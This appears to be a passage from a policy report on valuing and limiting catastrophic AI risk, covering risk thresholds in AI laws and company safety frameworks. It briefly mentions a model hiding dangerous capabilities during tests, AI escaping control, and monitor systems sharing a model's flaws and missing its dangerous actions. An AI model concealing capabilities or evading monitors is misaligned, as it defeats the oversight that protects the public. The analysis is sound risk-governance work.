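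The Dutch formula for individual risk allows a hundred times more risk from driving a car than from living near a factory, so an AI exactly as dangerous as traffic could still be unacceptable by that standard.

The benefits of AI could still be very large for people who had no say in its development. A more balanced transport analogy, from the Australian Treasury's lecture, is a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it. Whether the bridge is worth building depends on how much the crossing matters and how small the chance of collapse is. In some versions of a model by Growiec and Prettner, a typical person would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI.

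### What people would pay for safety

Traffic is useful for valuing a risk because economists can work out what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth from how much people pay for safer cars. They also use the higher wages people want for dangerous jobs. At $11.8 million per expected death prevented, a value Shulman and Thornley also used, cutting one American's chance of death over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $11,800, or $1,180 a year. That is about 1.3% of American GDP per person.

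Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). According to the Australian Treasury's summary, some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if they give no weight to future generations. The main version in which people care only about themselves justifies spending more than 8%. Jones compares this with the COVID pandemic, when it may have made sense to give up around 4% of GDP to limit deaths.

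This is the strongest use of the comparison. It relies on traffic only for an estimate of how much people value their own safety, and doesn't assume that the two hazards are alike in any other way. The estimate leaves out any further loss from everyone dying together, so people who care about humanity's survival should be willing to pay more. But the result still depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how much of the risk the money would remove. If nobody knew how to make AI safer, spending more would achieve nothing, however great the danger.

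An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs the risk against the benefits. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should continue to use it as long as

v < g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With these numbers, g/δ is 10. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, so they should start using AI. As they get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10.

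How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should continue for 40 years. If they survived, they would then be 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction would be about 1 in 3. If wellbeing levels off faster, in a way that economists consider at least as plausible, they should stop after less than five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Road safety data can't settle which assumption is right, because they come from people weighing tiny risks against modest sums.

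### When the alternative is ordinary death

Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives, since they would then be trading a chance of death for more years of life instead of for money. Nick Bostrom extends this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, which superintelligence might greatly reduce by curing diseases and slowing ageing.

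Suppose someone can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or another 400 if it arrives safely. If it kills everyone with probability p, their life expectancy with it is 400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 90%. On these assumptions, even a very dangerous technology would be worth developing. But the 400-year figure is at least as speculative as any estimate of p.

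Superintelligence could also be delayed, rather than built now or never. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, so a year's delay gives the average person about a 0.75% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. The delay still improves that person's chance of living to see the benefits if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Bostrom's models, which allow for this kind of safety progress, the best course under many assumptions is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

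The best delay differs greatly between people. In a rich country, a 20-year-old has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying within a year, and an 85-year-old roughly 1 in 10. A one-year pause that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be well worth it for the 20-year-old but not for the 85-year-old. Patients can decide about surgery for themselves, but a decision about superintelligence would apply to everyone. Anyone who also wants humanity to survive has a reason to wait longer than their own life expectancy alone would justify, because ageing kills individuals without ending humanity.

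## Could a limit on societal risk be written for AI?

An industrial limit on societal risk sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Nobody has yet adopted such a limit for AI. Some recent laws and company policies specify a number of deaths, but not how often an incident of that size may happen.

### Death thresholds in AI laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The law's text, in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set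 the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's final numbers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration and created an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the text from the New York State Senate, harm counts only if it comes from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

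The British criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which makes it a point on an F–N diagram. The American laws set only the number of deaths, so on the diagram they are a vertical line at 50, which a developer's curve can cross at any frequency. The word "material" presumably excludes very remote risks, but the laws do not specify how remote.

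These thresholds determine what developers must assess and report, not how much risk they may impose. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident, making false statements and breaking the company's own safety framework. A company that put a numerical limit in its framework would therefore risk a fine for exceeding it, and would be less likely to break a vague promise. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

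The EU AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks of general-purpose models to take account of severity and probability, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), but European law sets no number for either. This requirement has applied since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that no major regulatory framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

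### How companies set their limits

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on estimates of risk, but most chose capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. When a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is AI that speeds up AI development so much that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024.

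Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but the same capability can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. A model that can help design a biological weapon poses less risk if only a hundred vetted scientists can use it than if anyone can. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability thresholds mainly reflect whether harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that make it more or less likely.

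Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. On setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a severity with a probability. The table compares two of their definitions with the British criterion and the American laws:

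| Source | Severity | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| British criterion for industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
| California and New York laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None given |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None given |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given |

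The percentages depend on a demanding benchmark that SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, based on its own earlier proposal. They cover only what companies have written down, and Anthropic published a new version of its framework in February 2026. But the frameworks the researchers read lack probabilities regardless of how they are scored.

Some companies consider only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor had developed similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model saves few lives if people can get the same help elsewhere.

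However, total risk can grow over many decisions without anyone exceeding a limit. If each new model is allowed to add 5% to the existing risk, 20 releases could multiply it by about 2.7. Ziosi and colleagues call this worry a "boiling frog" problem, and report that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. They also mention a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Under that rule, the risk from each system cannot increase.

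### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues made one of the first detailed cases for risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. It would then trace the steps from the model's capabilities to the harm, work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and make those its capability thresholds. Because risk estimates are unreliable, the researchers want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

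*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, per unit of time. Until that is practical, it would accept a limit on the probability of a specific scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. An AI company would need measurable indicators of both its model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. It would also need experts to link those indicators to real harm, for instance by judging which hacking tasks a model must master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points.

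*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also recommends expected harm, which is probability times severity, as the basis for limits on misuse. A limit on expected harm avoids the contradictions of F–N limit lines, but regulators would still need to know probability and severity separately to tell frequent small incidents from a single enormous one.

Existing limits are little help in choosing a number for AI because they vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. The right number also depends on what the limit covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three. Similarly, a limit for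 AI-assisted biological attacks should be stricter than one for all AI disasters.

### No accident record and no largest accident

Experience alone cannot show that AI meets a limit as strict as the British one. Being 95% confident that incidents with 50 or more deaths happen no more than once in 5,000 years would require about 15,000 years without one.

Chemical engineers have the same difficulty with rare disasters, but they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of valves and pumps in many plants. AI developers can measure some of the steps to a disaster, such as how often users get past a safeguard in tests. They know much less about how many people would attempt an attack, and intelligence agencies may not share what they know. Models also change quickly, and a model might conceal a dangerous capability during a test.

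Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but errors can multiply. If each of five probabilities is too low by a factor of two, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

There is also no obvious maximum size for an AI accident. A gas cloud from a chemical plant can reach a limited number of people, but some researchers fear that an AI system beyond human control could kill everyone. If a hazard's curve followed the British line up to 8 billion deaths, accidents with more than 1,000 deaths would account for more than 70% of its expected deaths. But the line was drawn for industrial accidents, and extending it that far gives an arbitrary result, as explained in "Why extinction is not just a larger number of deaths". Regulators would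 have to choose a limit for extinction separately.

Companies have mostly avoided that choice. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Regulators could still limit incidents that cause, for example, 50 to 10,000 deaths, as long as nobody treats meeting that limit as evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptable.

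### Risks that add up or coincide

Suppose a regulator allows each AI developer a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an incident with 50 or more deaths. With six developers, the combined chance would be about 1 in 830 per year. If the limit applied to each model instead, and each developer had four models in use, the combined chance would be about 1 in 210. Regulators of chemical sites also have to choose which unit a limit applies to.

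Regulators could set a limit on total risk and divide it into allowances for developers, but they would have to reduce every allowance when a new company entered the market, and they could not enforce the allowances on developers abroad. New York's law counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates together when deciding whether the company is a large developer. A similar rule could stop a company from gaining extra allowances by splitting itself up.

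Failures may also coincide, because developers use similar training methods and many businesses rely on the same few models. Six developers might each have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an incident that kills 1,000 people, the most that the British line allows. If the incidents are independent, one happens about every 17,000 years on average. If a shared flaw causes all six at once, a single disaster kills 6,000 people every 100,000 years on average. Expected deaths are 0.06 a year in both cases, and both just meet the six developers' combined limit. If the line had a slope of 2 and the same limit at 1,000 deaths, the joint disaster would be six times too frequent.

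A limit with a slope of 1 can therefore be adequate for shared failures if the deaths only add up. But if the flaw also disabled AI systems that hospitals and power companies needed to respond, far more than 6,000 people could die.

A shared flaw can also make a single company's estimate badly wrong. A model and a second AI system that monitors it may fail together, like two cooling pumps with the same flawed valve. If the same training gave both the same flaw, the monitor might miss the dangerous actions it is meant to catch.

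Insurers call the danger of many losses at once "accumulation risk". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that current defences are mainly meant to keep individual organisations running when demand is too high, not to contain harmful behaviour across a large network of AI agents. It recommends that financial regulators start developing formal scenarios for accumulation risk. Without these scenarios, a limit for each developer would cover only part of the risk.

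### False precision and gaming

A numerical limit such as 1 in 5,000 can make guesswork look like measurement. It also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty makes this easy. 張 reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly say how large the risk of catastrophic harm was at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. If the companies have no good estimate, a legal limit might only lead them to invent one.

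In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies are deciding how much risk the public should bear, when democratic institutions should decide this. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk. This is a strong argument against letting companies choose their own limits, and Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should ideally set those limits. But on Starr's view, companies should still provide the risk estimates.

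The best reply to the worry about false precision is that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. A numerical limit would make them state and defend their estimate of that risk. Others could then check the estimate for mistakes, as reviewers did with the Reactor Safety Study. If a company later weakened a published limit, the change would also be obvious.

An uncertain estimate can still show that a risk exceeds a limit if the estimate is far above it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for five of the risks. A 10% chance over five years is about 1 in 47 a year. If regulators allowed such a catastrophe only once in 5,000 years, that risk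 would be about 100 times too high, and it would still be too high if the experts had overestimated it tenfold. By contrast, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year that could be wrong by a factor of ten would not show whether the risk met the limit.

A rough limit is therefore more useful for identifying clear dangers than for certifying that a model is safe. It would achieve little if regulators relied only on the companies' own figures, since a company is unlikely to submit an estimate that exceeds the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require outside assessors or make their own estimates.

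For now, the Dutch guide value, which authorities could exceed if they gave reasons, is a better model than a strict limit. An AI law could require each large developer to publish and justify its estimate of the yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people. California and New York already use the 50-death threshold, but without a yearly probability. Regulators would also need the power to act on the estimate. A Dutch authority could refuse a permit, whereas neither state's law lets officials block a model's release because the risk is too high.
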